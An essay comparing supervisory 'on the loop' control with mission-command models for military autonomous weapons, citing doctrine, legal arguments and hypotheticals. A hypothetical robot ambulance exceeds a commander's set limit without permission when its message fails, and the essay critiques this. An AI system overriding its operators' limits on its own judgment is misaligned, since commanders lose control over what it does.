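# Human on the loop or mission commander: supervising military autonomous systems as they come to know more

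## Degrees of human supervision and what the terms mean

Military autonomous systems are machines that carry out part of a military task without a human directing each step. Some only navigate or keep watch. Others find and attack targets, and militaries have had such weapons for decades. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) gives the example of the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that has defended US Navy ships since 1980. An operator normally controls it directly, but when more missiles arrive than a person can track, the operator can switch it to engage them automatically.

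Newer machines also do more of the work that comes before firing. They collect their own sensor data, work out what the data probably show, and act on the result. People who build, buy and regulate these machines disagree about what the human should do. Some want a supervisor who watches the machine and stops it when it errs, while others want a commander who sets its purpose, its limits and the risk it may run, and then leaves it to carry out the task. Both groups use terms that engineers, officers and officials coined for different purposes, and some of the disagreement is about what those terms mean.

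### In, on and out of the loop

The "loop" is the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and attacking it. A human is *in the loop* when the machine may attack only targets that a human has selected or approved. A human is *on the loop* when the machine selects and attacks targets by itself while a human watches and can stop it. A human is *out of the loop* when the machine selects and attacks targets after launch without anyone approving them, watching or being able to stop it.

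The Patriot air-defense missile can work in either of the first two ways. *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, by Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, describes its two modes. In the semi-automatic mode, an operator must approve each launch. In the automatic mode, the computer launches unless the operator vetoes its decision within about 15 seconds. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the V2U, which Russia deployed in February 2025, as an example of a weapon with the human out of the loop. The V2U is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it dives onto a target, and it can reportedly find, select and attack that target with no operator involved.

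*DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the Department of Defense directive that governs autonomy in US weapons, uses its own terms for degrees of human supervision. It defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to engage only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An autonomous weapon is operator-supervised if its design lets operators step in and end an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable.

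The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these categories to the loop terms. The two sets of terms correspond closely, except that the primer uses "autonomous" as another name for "out of the loop", whereas the directive also counts operator-supervised weapons as autonomous. An official who speaks of an autonomous weapon may therefore mean one that an operator supervises.

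| Loop term | Who selects the target | Can a human stop the attack? | Pentagon category | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | A human selects or approves it | Depends on the weapon | Semi-autonomous | Patriot, semi-automatic mode |
| On the loop | The machine | Yes, if there is time | Operator-supervised autonomous | Patriot, automatic mode |
| Out of the loop | The machine | No | Autonomous, without supervision | V2U, as reported |

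Having a human "in the loop" can mean less human control than many people assume. A "fire and forget" missile, which homes in on its target by itself after launch, counts as semi-autonomous because an operator chose the target beforehand, whether or not anyone can call the missile back.

The phrase "specific target group" is also imprecise. Under the directive, it covers a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a model of tank. In a hypothetical from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then hunt them one by one, the directive does not make clear whether a human has selected those targets.

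Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, would drop the loop terms. They suggest that a human oversees the weapon throughout the attack, which has never been the case with ordinary guided missiles. They also confuse the tactical loop around a single shot with the operational loop, in which a commander authorizes force and sends the weapon out. Recent official language is similarly ambiguous. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, covers targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026. The doctrine uses "human in the loop" to mean that a human initiates the action, and it also describes an expected move to systems in which AI initiates and humans monitor. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions", which could mean only that a commander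 approved the operation. The terms remain usable as long as they refer only to who selects the target and who can stop the attack.

### What a machine can do and what it may do

According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon classifies weapon autonomy mainly by the operator's role rather than the weapon's sophistication. A very capable machine can therefore fall into the most restrictive category. The Altius, a tube-launched drone from the US company Anduril, appears to be an example.

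The Altius drone is an autonomous weapon if the term is defined only by what a system can do. Crews can program it before takeoff to search for and strike a target with no remote pilot, according to Michigan Public's *He created Oculus headsets as a teenager* (2024), an NPR report. Anduril, which makes the drone, also says it has demonstrated target recognition and autonomous coordinated strikes, according to Aviation Week's *Anduril Introduces Loitering Munition Warheads For Altius Drones*.

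In The War Zone's *Our First Look At The ALTIUS-700M Loitering Munition Obliterating A Target* (2024), Anduril says that a human orders a strike once the ALTIUS-700M has identified a target, and the onboard software then flies the final approach. At a demonstration in 2023, one soldier ran two of the drones, one carrying sensors and the other a warhead. They searched for signals and located a surface-to-air missile site. The soldier marked the site as hostile and authorized the strike, and the software then sent the sensor drone to inspect the damage.

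Anduril has marketed the Altius as having an operator on the loop. In a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive said that the operator makes the final call on each attack. Just Security points out that this puts the human in the loop and makes the weapon semi-autonomous in practice. Anduril's founder, however, stressed to NPR that the drones need no guidance from a soldier after launch. The two accounts are compatible if the founder was describing what the drone can do and the chief executive was describing what its users permit. The evidence is thin because nearly all of it comes from the manufacturer.

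Attacks are hard to classify afterwards because a system may be able to do more than it is permitted to do. Just Security gives the example of the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone whose manufacturer states that a human operator carries out its precision strikes. A 2021 United Nations report described the drone's use in Libya's civil war, apparently without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded from the report that the drone had operated fully autonomously, which the manufacturer disputes.

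We cannot tell what a human supervisor actually does from what the machine is able or permitted to do. The Patriot can run in either mode, and Cummings and colleagues report that crews typically left it in the automatic one. The operator then formally has a veto, but the mode's name is no evidence that 15 seconds in front of a screen amounts to a judgment. Likewise, a soldier who must authorize every strike may study each image or simply press the button.

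### Supervisory control

Engineers call this kind of work human supervisory control. Cummings and colleagues define it as a process in which a human intermittently gives commands to a computer and receives feedback from it, while the computer is connected to the task through sensors and actuators. An operator who sends a drone to a waypoint, turns to something else and comes back to check on it is supervising, whereas a pilot with a hand on the stick controls the aircraft continuously. In this broad sense, a human on the loop and a mission commander are both supervisors, but they differ in how often they intervene and in what they intervene on.

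In 1978 Sheridan and William Verplank published a scale of ten levels of automation, from a human who does everything to a computer that does everything and ignores the human. At the fifth level, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At the sixth, it gives the human a limited time to veto the action before carrying it out. The Patriot's two modes correspond to these two levels.

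A number of this kind works well for a single decision but poorly for a whole weapon. Later researchers, including Sheridan, therefore divided a task into four stages: acquiring information, analyzing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level. As Anduril describes its use, the Altius would have a high level of automation for searching and identifying, a lower level for the decision to strike, which a human approves, and a higher level again for the final dive.

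Scharre (2015), in *Between a Roomba and a Terminator*, calls "full autonomy" a meaningless term. An "autonomous" car drives itself, but a person still chooses where it goes, so it is autonomous only in some functions. The human's relation to the machine, the machine's complexity and the function it performs vary independently, so Scharre treats them separately. A land mine and a toaster both use simple switches and work with the human out of the loop, and the mine is more dangerous only because of its function. For the same reason, a ship that navigates alone for weeks may not alarm people, while a gun that selects its own targets for ten seconds does. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, abandoned "levels of autonomy".

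### Command, control and the mission commander

The idea of the human as commander comes from military practice. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) traces mission command back some 150 years to the Prussian Army, where it was called *Auftragstaktik*, or mission-type tactics. A superior tells subordinates what to achieve and why, and leaves them to decide how. Subordinates can then act without consulting their superiors first, according to a C4ISRNET article on autonomous forces. Some German units practiced mission command in both world wars. The United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand all endorse it today, and NATO has made it its overall philosophy of command.

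The main tool is the commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose, method and desired end state. When the plan fails or they lose radio contact, subordinates can use it to work out what their commander would want.

Command and control differ, although soldiers usually name them together. Australian doctrine, which Hepworth and colleagues quote, lists five elements of command: a commander has responsibility, authority and accountability, and also makes decisions and leads. Control is narrower, covering authority over part of what a subordinate organization does, and it concerns carrying out orders. A commander can delegate much of the control and still keep command.

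Mission command is the US Army's approach to command and control, according to the U.S. Army's *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine*. The U.S. Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command* lists the doctrine's seven principles as competence, trust, shared understanding, mission orders, commander's intent, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. Delegation often falls short of this doctrine even among humans, and in the same article General Townsend concedes that many soldiers find the idea "confusing or insincere".

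A mission commander keeps watching after sending a subordinate out, but watches the mission more than each of the subordinate's moves. Hepworth and colleagues list four functions of mission command: establishing intent, assigning roles, setting constraints, and monitoring the situation and its progress.

All of this doctrine concerns people. In a 2020 paper published by the Association of the U.S. Army (AUSA), the security scholar Robert Bunker observed that no military theorist had imagined armed robots when the idea took shape. Partly for that reason, "mission commander" has no single agreed definition when applied to machines. It is already a job title in the crews of today's uncrewed vehicles. Cook and Smallman (2013), in *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*, drew on experts who had served as vehicle operators, sensor operators and mission commanders. They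 also described a Pentagon plan to merge the work of two or three such people into one post, in which one person would oversee several vehicles and track goals and tasks instead of individual machines. Hepworth and colleagues mean something more ambitious, a human who delegates authority to a machine within the commander's intent. They call this arrangement meaningful human command. In the debate between the two views, a mission commander is the human who sets a machine's purpose, limits and acceptable risk and leaves execution to it.

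One person can fill both roles. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sneak Peek* describes a demonstration of Lattice, the Anduril software that also runs the Altius. Before the flight, planners draw the area that the drones will patrol, choose their formations and behavior, and can require them to wait for permission before they engage. In the demonstration, an engineer gave that permission by voice. If the same person plans the mission and gives permission, that person commands the mission and keeps the final say over each attack. That person could instead let the drones attack without asking and keep only a veto.

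### Information and knowledge

Much of the case for leaving execution to machines rests on how much they now "know", which can refer to information or knowledge. *Information* is the data a machine receives, such as a radar return, a camera image or a position report from another drone. *Knowledge* is a model of the world, the task and the rules that lets the machine interpret those data. A Pentagon definition of AI that Hepworth and colleagues cite describes the step from information to knowledge. The system perceives an environment, abstracts its perceptions into models, and uses the models to formulate options for information or action. None of this implies that the machine understands anything in the way a person does.

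The swarm that arrives to find the tank formation scattered has plenty of information, and its cameras may show every vehicle in the valley. To act as its commander intended, it also needs a model of the world good enough to distinguish a tank from a tractor, a model of the task that determines whether a lone tank still belongs to the formation, and rules about what it must do when it cannot tell. Sharper cameras would help it distinguish tanks from tractors but would do little to improve its model of the task or its rules.

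People can also have information they fail to use. According to C4ISRNET, Robert Brown, who directed a Pentagon task force on operations across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace, told a 2019 symposium that soldiers with overwhelming information often wait for a perfect picture that never comes or disregard the information. Giving a supervisor more screens therefore may not improve their understanding of what the machine is doing.

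As machines do more of the interpreting, a human can either monitor them with the means to stop them, or set their purpose and limits beforehand and leave the execution to them. Which role the human should take depends on whether a machine's knowledge can replace a person's attention, and whether that person could intervene in time. It also depends on how far the machine's record on the task justifies trusting it, and who is responsible for the harm when that trust proves misplaced.

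## The case for a supervisor who can stop the machine

Advocates of close supervision want a person to judge each use of force, or at least to be able to stop it. They disagree about what should happen when that person does nothing. With a veto, the machine attacks unless its supervisor stops it, whereas a rule of consent makes it wait for the supervisor's approval. The Patriot gives its operator a veto in automatic mode and requires the operator's consent in semi-automatic mode.

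In *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, an essay for NATO's air power centre, Cowen and Williams (2021) call the two arrangements "management by exception" and "management by consent". They favor consent because an operator who must approve each step has to stay engaged, while one who only watches for exceptions tends to trust the machine and disregard evidence against it. They would fall back on the veto only when there is almost no time to respond, as may be the case against hypersonic missiles. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) also vary control with the circumstances, adapting a five-level scale of human control from the roboticist Noel Sharkey and proposing if-then rules that set the required level by factors such as where a weapon operates and how it performs its tasks.

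A system can look as if it requires consent when it offers only a veto. Lena Trabucco, a legal scholar writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, imagines a Reaper drone that detects enemy forces in a vehicle. The drone predicts that the vehicle will enter a residential area in 15 seconds and requests authorization to strike. One operator is still deliberating when the drone fires, with a second left, and kills six noncombatants. The drone was set to fire unless an operator refused. Trabucco uses the story to argue that designers and planners also control the weapon. The story supports requiring consent equally well, because a drone that needed approval would not have fired.

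### Meaningful human control

These advocates want what is usually called meaningful human control. The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase in *Killer Robots* (2013), a reply to a doctrine note from the UK Ministry of Defence. The note described an uncrewed aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, who authorizes the attack. The ministry thought it "only a small technical step" from there to an aircraft that fires on its own sensor data. It considered such attacks legal as long as the system assessed the legal principles properly.

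Article 36 disagreed and set three requirements for control:

- **Information.** The operator and the planners need to know the target area, the mission's objectives, the weapon's likely effects there and why the system suggested a particular object as a target.
- **Action.** A human must start the attack by a positive act.
- **Accountability.** The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the outcome.

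These requirements apply to each individual attack. One attack may include several targets, but Article 36 argues that control stops being meaningful once a weapon carries out a series of attacks that each need fresh thought about the target and its surroundings. Someone will always set some parameters for an autonomous weapon's mission, and the group says plainly that this is not enough. Human Rights Watch (2016) likewise wants humans to control individual attacks, "not simply overall operations". Anyone who wants a mission commander has to reject that position or show that setting the parameters can amount to control of the attack. Many people now use the phrase "meaningful human control" without adding "over individual attacks". UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, points out that it can then mean control over a whole weapon or over its critical functions.

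Trabucco finds little new in the three requirements. She argues that the law of armed conflict already obliges attackers to gather information, and that accountability comes after the attack, so it does not affect how the weapon behaves. If she is right, only the requirement of a positive act changes what the machine does.

The 2013 list did not include a means of stopping an attack. Most of the later lists did, and some added conditions for the machine and its operator. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) collects four of the later lists, from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and Article 36 itself, which published a longer list in 2016.

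| Condition | Article 36, 2013 | ICRAC, 2014 | CNAS, 2015 | Article 36, 2016 | ICRC, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate information | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Time | Not listed | Enough to deliberate | Not listed | Timely judgment | Not listed |
| Means of stopping the attack | Not listed | Yes | Not listed | Yes | Yes |
| Predictable or tested system | Not listed | Not listed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
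| Trained operator | Not listed | Not listed | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |

The lists have only information in common. Governments have not agreed on a definition either. According to the philosopher Wood (2026), the UN's expert group on these weapons now uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Wood suspects that some states found the older phrase too political.

### What the supervisor has to do

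To use a veto, a supervisor has to monitor the machine, recognize an error, decide whether to step in, intervene and confirm that the intervention worked. A failure at any of these steps can let the wrong attack go ahead.

Monitoring depends on what the machine shows and how it shows it. Trabucco points out that an operator may respond differently to a 95 percent chance that a target is hostile than to a 5 percent chance that it is not, although the two mean the same thing. Cowen and Williams propose displaying the steps behind the machine's recommendation and having the operator criticize them and work through alternatives.

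To recognize an error, the supervisor must know what normal operation looks like. Cowen and Williams give the example of an uncrewed boat that must hold position for a launch. If seaweed fouls the propeller, the software can raise the engine's power to compensate. The boat stays in place, so the supervisor sees nothing wrong until the problem exceeds what the software can correct and the system suddenly fails. Engineers call such automation brittle. Cowen and Williams want the software to report that it is compensating, and how quickly conditions are changing, while the supervisor can still act. They also recommend regular practice with simulated emergencies, since long uneventful watches make operators complacent.

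Predictability also depends on where and for how long the machine operates. Article 36 (2016) argues that, in equally complex surroundings, a larger area and a longer mission always mean less control. After the attack begins, people may enter the area or the commander's aims may change. The surroundings matter as much as the size, so a commander may understand a large stretch of open sea better than a small area on land.

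The decision itself takes time, and ICRAC wants the person making it to have enough time to consider the nature of the target, whether attacking it is necessary and what incidental harm may follow. The US Army's C-RAM, a gun that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds, leaves its operator very little time. DiNapoli quotes a former operator who says that pressing the authorization button "starts to reach the limits" of human reaction. Experiments on attention and workload can measure how often people manage the task, but whatever the results, a reflex doesn't count as a judgment if deliberation is required.

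Intervention requires a control that works and a crew that understands it. In August 2017 the US destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker in the Singapore Strait, and ten sailors died. As DiNapoli recounts, the ship's touch-screen steering system was in a backup mode that let one station take control from another. Control shifted inadvertently from the helm to a neighboring station, and while the confused crew tried to regain it, the ship turned into the tanker's path. The Navy blamed the crew, but the National Transportation Safety Board found that the system's design had made their errors more likely. Although the steering system was not an autonomous weapon, the accident suggests that an override that looks adequate on paper may fail in use.

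The supervisor must then check that the machine has obeyed. The McCain's crew needed to know which station was steering. A person supervising a swarm may be unable to follow every drone, but DiNapoli argues that they still have control if prompt feedback lets them make a correction. He compares this to stopping a microwave when the popcorn starts to burn. Such control can prevent further mistakes, but it can't save anyone killed by the first one.

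*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) turns a similar set of conditions into a score. It rates a cyber weapon from 0 to 1 on how well the state using it understands it, can predict it, can override it, has time to intervene and can audit its decisions. The overall score is a weighted average:

MHC(*w*) = Σ *w*<sub>d</sub> × score<sub>d</sub>(*w*), where the weights *w*<sub>d</sub> add up to 1.

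The paper reports no published study that establishes what the weights should be. An average also suits this purpose poorly, because the weakest condition matters more than the average to a supervisor who has to stop an attack. With equal weights, a weapon that nobody can override would still score 0.8 if it were perfect in every other respect.

### Context that nobody specified

Advocates of supervision argue that a person can respond to facts nobody thought to put into the machine's instructions. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, bases this argument on his experience leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan. In August 2009 his platoon was 20 hours into a firefight in the mountains of Khowst. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorized them to fire,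 and they shot at the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded, one by a gunshot and the other by a ricochet that nearly blinded him.

Ramos writes that "AI computes; it does not judge," and concludes that machines should inform such decisions but not make them. He accepts that software comparing the sensor feeds might have flagged a contradiction that day, and that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse them. In a city, though, a child crouching by the road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and soldiers have to infer which from behavior and social cues.

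The firefight is awkward evidence for this conclusion, because Ramos made the wrong decision despite having human judgment, experienced troops and several sources that agreed. The episode best supports adding a second check on the human. The street example bears more directly on his claim, but it assumes that software cannot learn to read the same cues. Chateigner (2026), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Military Operations*, makes a similar but more limited claim, that humanitarian law presupposes capacities for judgment that current AI systems lack. Such arguments weaken as the systems improve.

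DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, argues for keeping a human even though he thinks an AI system could outperform people at key parts of the legal assessment. His reason is that someone on one side of a war must recognize the humanity of the people on the other. In his example, an autonomous Reaper drone follows enemy fighters through a crowded city, waits until they turn into a quieter street, then fires and kills several civilians. DiNapoli assumes that the strike is lawful because the deaths are not excessive and the drone took feasible precautions. But the fighters were one block from a clearing with no civilians, and a human might have waited until they reached it.

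A programmer could have told the drone to wait for the clearing, but we know to write that rule only because we now know about the problem in this street. The argument for a supervisor is that the drone will face choices in other streets that no one wrote a rule for. This supports requiring the operator's consent more than giving the operator a veto, because the operator has to notice the clearing before the drone fires.

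### Judgment about a particular attack

Article 36's legal argument does not depend on how capable machines become. Under the rule of proportionality, the civilian harm expected from an attack must not be excessive compared with the military advantage. Article 36 argues that no formula fixes the point at which harm becomes excessive, so the rule calls for a moral judgment. It adds that the law draws its authority from people who repeatedly choose to comply when they could do otherwise, a choice that a machine programmed to comply does not make.

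In its 2016 paper, the group Article 36 finds the same requirement in the structure of the law. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions places duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", whom the group takes to be human. They must verify the target, choose the means of attack, assess the military advantage in the circumstances at the time, and sometimes cancel or suspend the attack. On this reading, a machine may not move from one attack to the next without a new human judgment and a way for the human to act on it.

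The main concern in the paper is that militaries will stretch the meaning of "an attack". If a commander could count a month of strikes across a province as one attack, a single approval would cover all of them. The operation might look lawful when judged by its overall expected results and still include many unlawful strikes.

Trabucco replies that the law does not explicitly require human control, and that a weapon that passes legal review can comply with the law without it. Article 36 concedes the first point, which is one reason it wants a treaty. Its argument also leaves open how large an attack may be, but it does show that a veto alone would be insufficient on this reading, because someone has to assess the target before there is an attack to cancel. Digital Watch's *The human element in decisions about the use of force* reports that most participants in the international debate agree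 that control should mean more than a chance to abort at the last moment.

A human decision also gives investigators somewhere to start. After the shooting in Khowst, Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. A supervisor who could have stopped a strike can likewise explain why they let it continue. That explanation is useful only if the supervisor had the information and time to act. Otherwise the supervisor may take the blame for a poor design, as the McCain's crew initially did.

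### Control without the loop

DiNapoli defends meaningful human control but wants the Pentagon to stop describing it in terms of a loop. He objects that the metaphor sets no standard for what the human does, since someone asleep at the controls is as much "in the loop" as someone studying the target. He also argues that the metaphor draws attention away from designers and testers, and that the loop's boundaries are arbitrary. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the loop includes steering, but on the loop if it covers only the car's speed.

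DiNapoli's own test is whether a human keeps "the ability to understand and shape" the system's outcomes. People can exercise this control as designers and testers, as operators, or as supervisors, and less control in one role requires more in another. He compares this to a father walking in a park with his own child and a neighbor's. The father trusts his own child to stop at the road because he has spent years teaching her, but he may have to take the neighbor's child by the hand.

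This test is considerably weaker than Article 36's. DiNapoli rejects a general requirement that humans be able to intervene, partly because many countries already use defensive weapons that give humans little chance to do so. He also says that overseeing a system need not mean controlling each targeting decision. Good testing could therefore make up for light supervision in his view, but not in Article 36's, because a tester cannot judge months in advance whether a particular attack will be justified.

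### Whether close control defeats the purpose of autonomy

Critics say that this much control removes the reason for building autonomous weapons. Wood calls some strict versions of meaningful human control "bans in disguise". Trabucco argues that human decisions about targets can be slow and prone to error, so requiring a positive act "negates the added advantage" of autonomy. Hepworth and colleagues see the same tension between controlling a system and keeping it capable.

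However, much of the advantage remains. A machine can still search, navigate, track targets and compare sensor data under a rule of consent, as the Altius reportedly does. Ramos wants that kind of help. The supervisor also does not have to repeat the machine's work. DiNapoli compares the supervisor to a conductor, who can direct an orchestra without playing every instrument.

The drawbacks of requiring human consent are greatest when there are only seconds to respond, and some advocates, such as Cowen and Williams, accept a veto instead in those cases. Article 36 noted in 2013 that the case for the lawful use of ship guns like the Phalanx relies on operators who understand the sensors and control where and for how long the guns run. These guns defend a small area against objects that are easy to distinguish, so they are a poor precedent for a drone hunting people in a city.

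Wood's charge is partly right, but Article 36 openly calls for a ban on weapons that do not allow "deliberative moral reasoning by human beings for each individual attack". Such a ban would mean giving up whatever military advantage those weapons offer. DiNapoli adds that if losing an advantage were reason enough to reject a restriction, it would be reason enough to reject every other restriction in war.

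The hardest case is a war in which targets arrive faster than people can assess them. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* describes this danger in Ukraine, where a military can keep a human in the loop in name even when there are more targets than any operator can review. Marijan's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* warns that faster targeting can make human judgment procedural instead of reflective. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* accepts that Western militaries cannot keep their present oversight at machine speed, and argues that they should redesign it, agree now on which judgments must remain human, and treat good oversight as a strategic advantage.

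Besides redesign, an advocate of consent has to accept a limit on how fast the force attacks. If operators can properly assess only 20 targets an hour, the force may attack no more than 20 an hour, however many the software finds. That could mean losing ground or soldiers to an enemy who accepts no such limit.

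## The case for a human who commands the mission

If a person must approve every attack, a force can attack no faster than its people can assess targets. Advocates of a mission commander would remove that limit by having the person make the important decisions before the machine sets out.

Hepworth and colleagues make the most developed case for having a human command the mission. They see a conflict between close control and autonomy. The same conflict exists among people, since an officer who approves each of a subordinate's moves has delegated very little.

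Hepworth and colleagues think the conflict is sharper in war than in farming or rescue work. An army gains an advantage by sensing, deciding and acting faster than its enemy, and it loses some of that advantage whenever a machine waits for a person. The enemy also attacks whatever the army depends on, including the radio link through which a supervisor watches. Armies already assign responsibility through the chain of command, so Hepworth and colleagues see no need to tie it to an override. Their argument from speed is weak when a drone has watched a parked truck for an hour, because the drone loses little by asking first.

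Under the alternative, called "human command, AI-supported control", designers and officers would give the machine constraints and preferences that reflect the law, ethics and doctrine under which its commander works. They would not try to foresee everything the machine does, since that may be impossible in war. The machine could also split its task and hand the parts to other machines, so the commander might never see some of the orders.

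### Mission command principles applied to machines

Doctrine written for people does not apply unchanged to machines. In *Mission Command and Armed Robotic Systems Command and Control*, Bunker (2020) judged which principles of mission command a machine could meet. Hepworth and colleagues revised those ratings for the six principles that Western militaries list most often.

| Principle | Bunker | Hepworth and colleagues | What it becomes for a machine |
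|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | No | The commander's confidence in the machine, with nothing in return |
| Shared understanding | In part | Yes, as functional confidence | A working model of the mission, its limits and the intent |
| Commander's intent | In part | Yes | Objectives and constraints that bound its choices |
| Mission orders | In part | Yes | A result to achieve, without a prescribed method |
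| Disciplined initiative | In part | Yes, within set bounds | Solving problems that nobody programmed it for |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes | Estimating risks and staying below a threshold |

Mutual trust between a commander and a machine fails because the machine does not trust anyone. The commander can still gain confidence in the machine by seeing it work, and Hepworth and colleagues think this may be enough if the machine is reliable and humans keep oversight of it.

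The rating for risk acceptance covers only part of what an officer must do under the principle. A machine can manage risk by estimating the chance that the enemy will detect it on each of three routes and choosing a route where that chance is below the threshold. But it has nothing to lose if the estimate is wrong, so the commander still has to accept the risk.

Hepworth and colleagues raised the four partial ratings because of recent advances in AI and a story they wrote about a robot vehicle. The story illustrates how the principles might work together, but it is not evidence that a machine can meet them. They concede that researchers have measured shared understanding only from the human side and have not defined it for the machine. They also accept that a machine is more likely to misread its orders in complex surroundings. "In part" still seems the better rating, except perhaps for simple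 tasks in simple places.

### A casualty evacuation

In the story, a loitering munition hits an armored vehicle and leaves a soldier unconscious and needing urgent surgery. Enemy air defenses make it too dangerous to send an aircraft. The commander turns to an uncrewed ground vehicle, which the army trained, tested and certified for such missions in the preceding months.

The commander gives the order aloud, stating the priorities, the main control measures and the end state, which is the soldier in surgical care. The vehicle's console then shows three routes:

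- a direct route over open ground, which is the fastest and the most exposed
- an off-road route partly under trees, where debris may block the way
- a steep, narrow route that is well hidden but slow and could exhaust the vehicle's energy.

The commander can see each route's expected time, chance of detection, energy use and chance of a breakdown. After trying different speeds and sensor settings, the commander picks the route under the trees.

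The commander then sets the limits. Concealment takes priority over speed. The vehicle must report at once if its exposure to detection rises above normal limits. If leaving the planned route adds more than 5 percent to the expected travel time, the vehicle must notify the commander and recommend what to do. Before setting out, it repeats back the mission, the route and the main constraints.

Dry ground makes the vehicle raise more dust than expected, so it slows down to stay hidden, which adds 2 to 3 percent to the journey. The vehicle makes that change alone and reports it in a short message. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the way around adds 7 percent, so the vehicle refers the decision to the commander. When the message does not get through, the vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander receives the notice partway through the detour and approves it, and the soldier reaches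 the hospital.

Hepworth and colleagues treat the detour as disciplined initiative. Nobody had programmed the vehicle for a fallen tree, and it derived its response from the intent to save the soldier, stay hidden and avoid delay. The commander had also ranked concealment above speed, so speed was the one to give up. Still, the vehicle exceeded a limit without permission, and approval came only once it was already on its way. A commander who knew of an ambush on the detour would have refused. The choice is easy to defend for an ambulance, because waiting could have killed the soldier. A weapon that treated its limits the same way could attack something its commander had meant to rule out.

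### Directives written in advance

The philosopher and cognitive scientist Devitt (2023) proposes a much tighter arrangement in an earlier work also titled *Meaningful Human Command*. Devitt models it on medicine's advance care directive, in which patients record what treatment they want in case they later become unable to decide. In an advance control directive, the commander would authorize beforehand what a machine may do when nobody will be able to deliberate or intervene.

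The commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers and operational experts, working through scenarios in simulation. They would slow down fast systems, such as cyber defenses, until people could examine each decision, and speed up slow ones, such as undersea surveillance, to help people stay attentive. Devitt also applies the medical standard of informed consent. A commander who signs the directive based on partial or misleading information has not made a free decision and cannot bear full moral responsibility for it.

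Devitt suggests nine kinds of content for the directive. Some would appear in any order, such as the permitted missions, the commander's goals and risk preferences, and the legal obligations. The directive would also describe the machine and its operating conditions, divide responsibility between the manufacturer and the commander, and cover safety procedures, the recovery of damaged machines and the records investigators will need.

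The two proposals share a name but differ on the machine's initiative. The ambulance in the story departs from a limit because the intent seems to require it. Under Devitt's scheme, a machine compares what it senses with the scenarios in its directive and carries out actions people chose beforehand. Its orders would spell out many more options and branches than orders to people, which leave room for interpretation. That gives up much of what mission command was meant to achieve. Devitt's own example is the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led to disaster for the British.

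The medical comparison also counts against the proposal, as Devitt admits. A wealth of evidence shows that advance care directives are only weakly linked to the outcomes that matter. Patients' conditions change quickly, and nobody can talk through every combination of illness and treatment. War is hardly easier to foresee. Devitt answers that people can restrict a machine to functions they can plan for. That supports directives for narrow tasks, such as sending a torpedo to disable a ship, better than for a long patrol among civilians.

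### A mission order for an uncrewed patrol

An invented example shows what such an order must specify. Four drones, each armed with two missiles, patrol a road at night to keep enemy tanks away from a bridge while a brigade withdraws across it. The drones identify vehicles by radar and sound. They can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer, a limitation Wood uses in a similar example.

| Element | What the commander orders |
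|---|---|
| Purpose | Keep enemy tanks from reaching the bridge until the brigade has crossed |
| Area | The road for 8 km east of the bridge and 1 km on either side, except for a village and a quarry |
| Time limit | 22:00 to 04:00, or until the brigade has crossed if that is earlier |
| Permitted targets | Tanks moving toward the bridge, when radar and sound both match |
| Prohibitions | Wheeled vehicles, and anything within 500 m of a building on the map |
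| Risk threshold | At most a 1 in 100 chance that the target is not a tank; loss of up to two drones |
| Events that require a report | Each attack; a tank that stops or turns back; a tracked vehicle leaving the quarry, with no attack on it before a reply |
| Conditions for aborting | Several wheeled vehicles traveling together, who may be refugees; conflicting readings from two drones; loss of a third drone |

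Within these limits the drones choose their own search pattern, which of them follows which tank, and when to fire. They do not choose what to do about the quarry. A tracked vehicle that leaves the quarry at midnight is probably a bulldozer, but the drones' sensors cannot confirm this.

The order has to specify whether the drones must wait for an answer after each kind of report. The ambulance's order required a notice and a recommendation but did not require the vehicle to wait. A prohibition also works only if the machine can detect what is prohibited. Forbidding attacks near people on foot would achieve little here, because radar and sound may not reveal them. The commander would need drones with thermal cameras, or a road where nobody walks at night.

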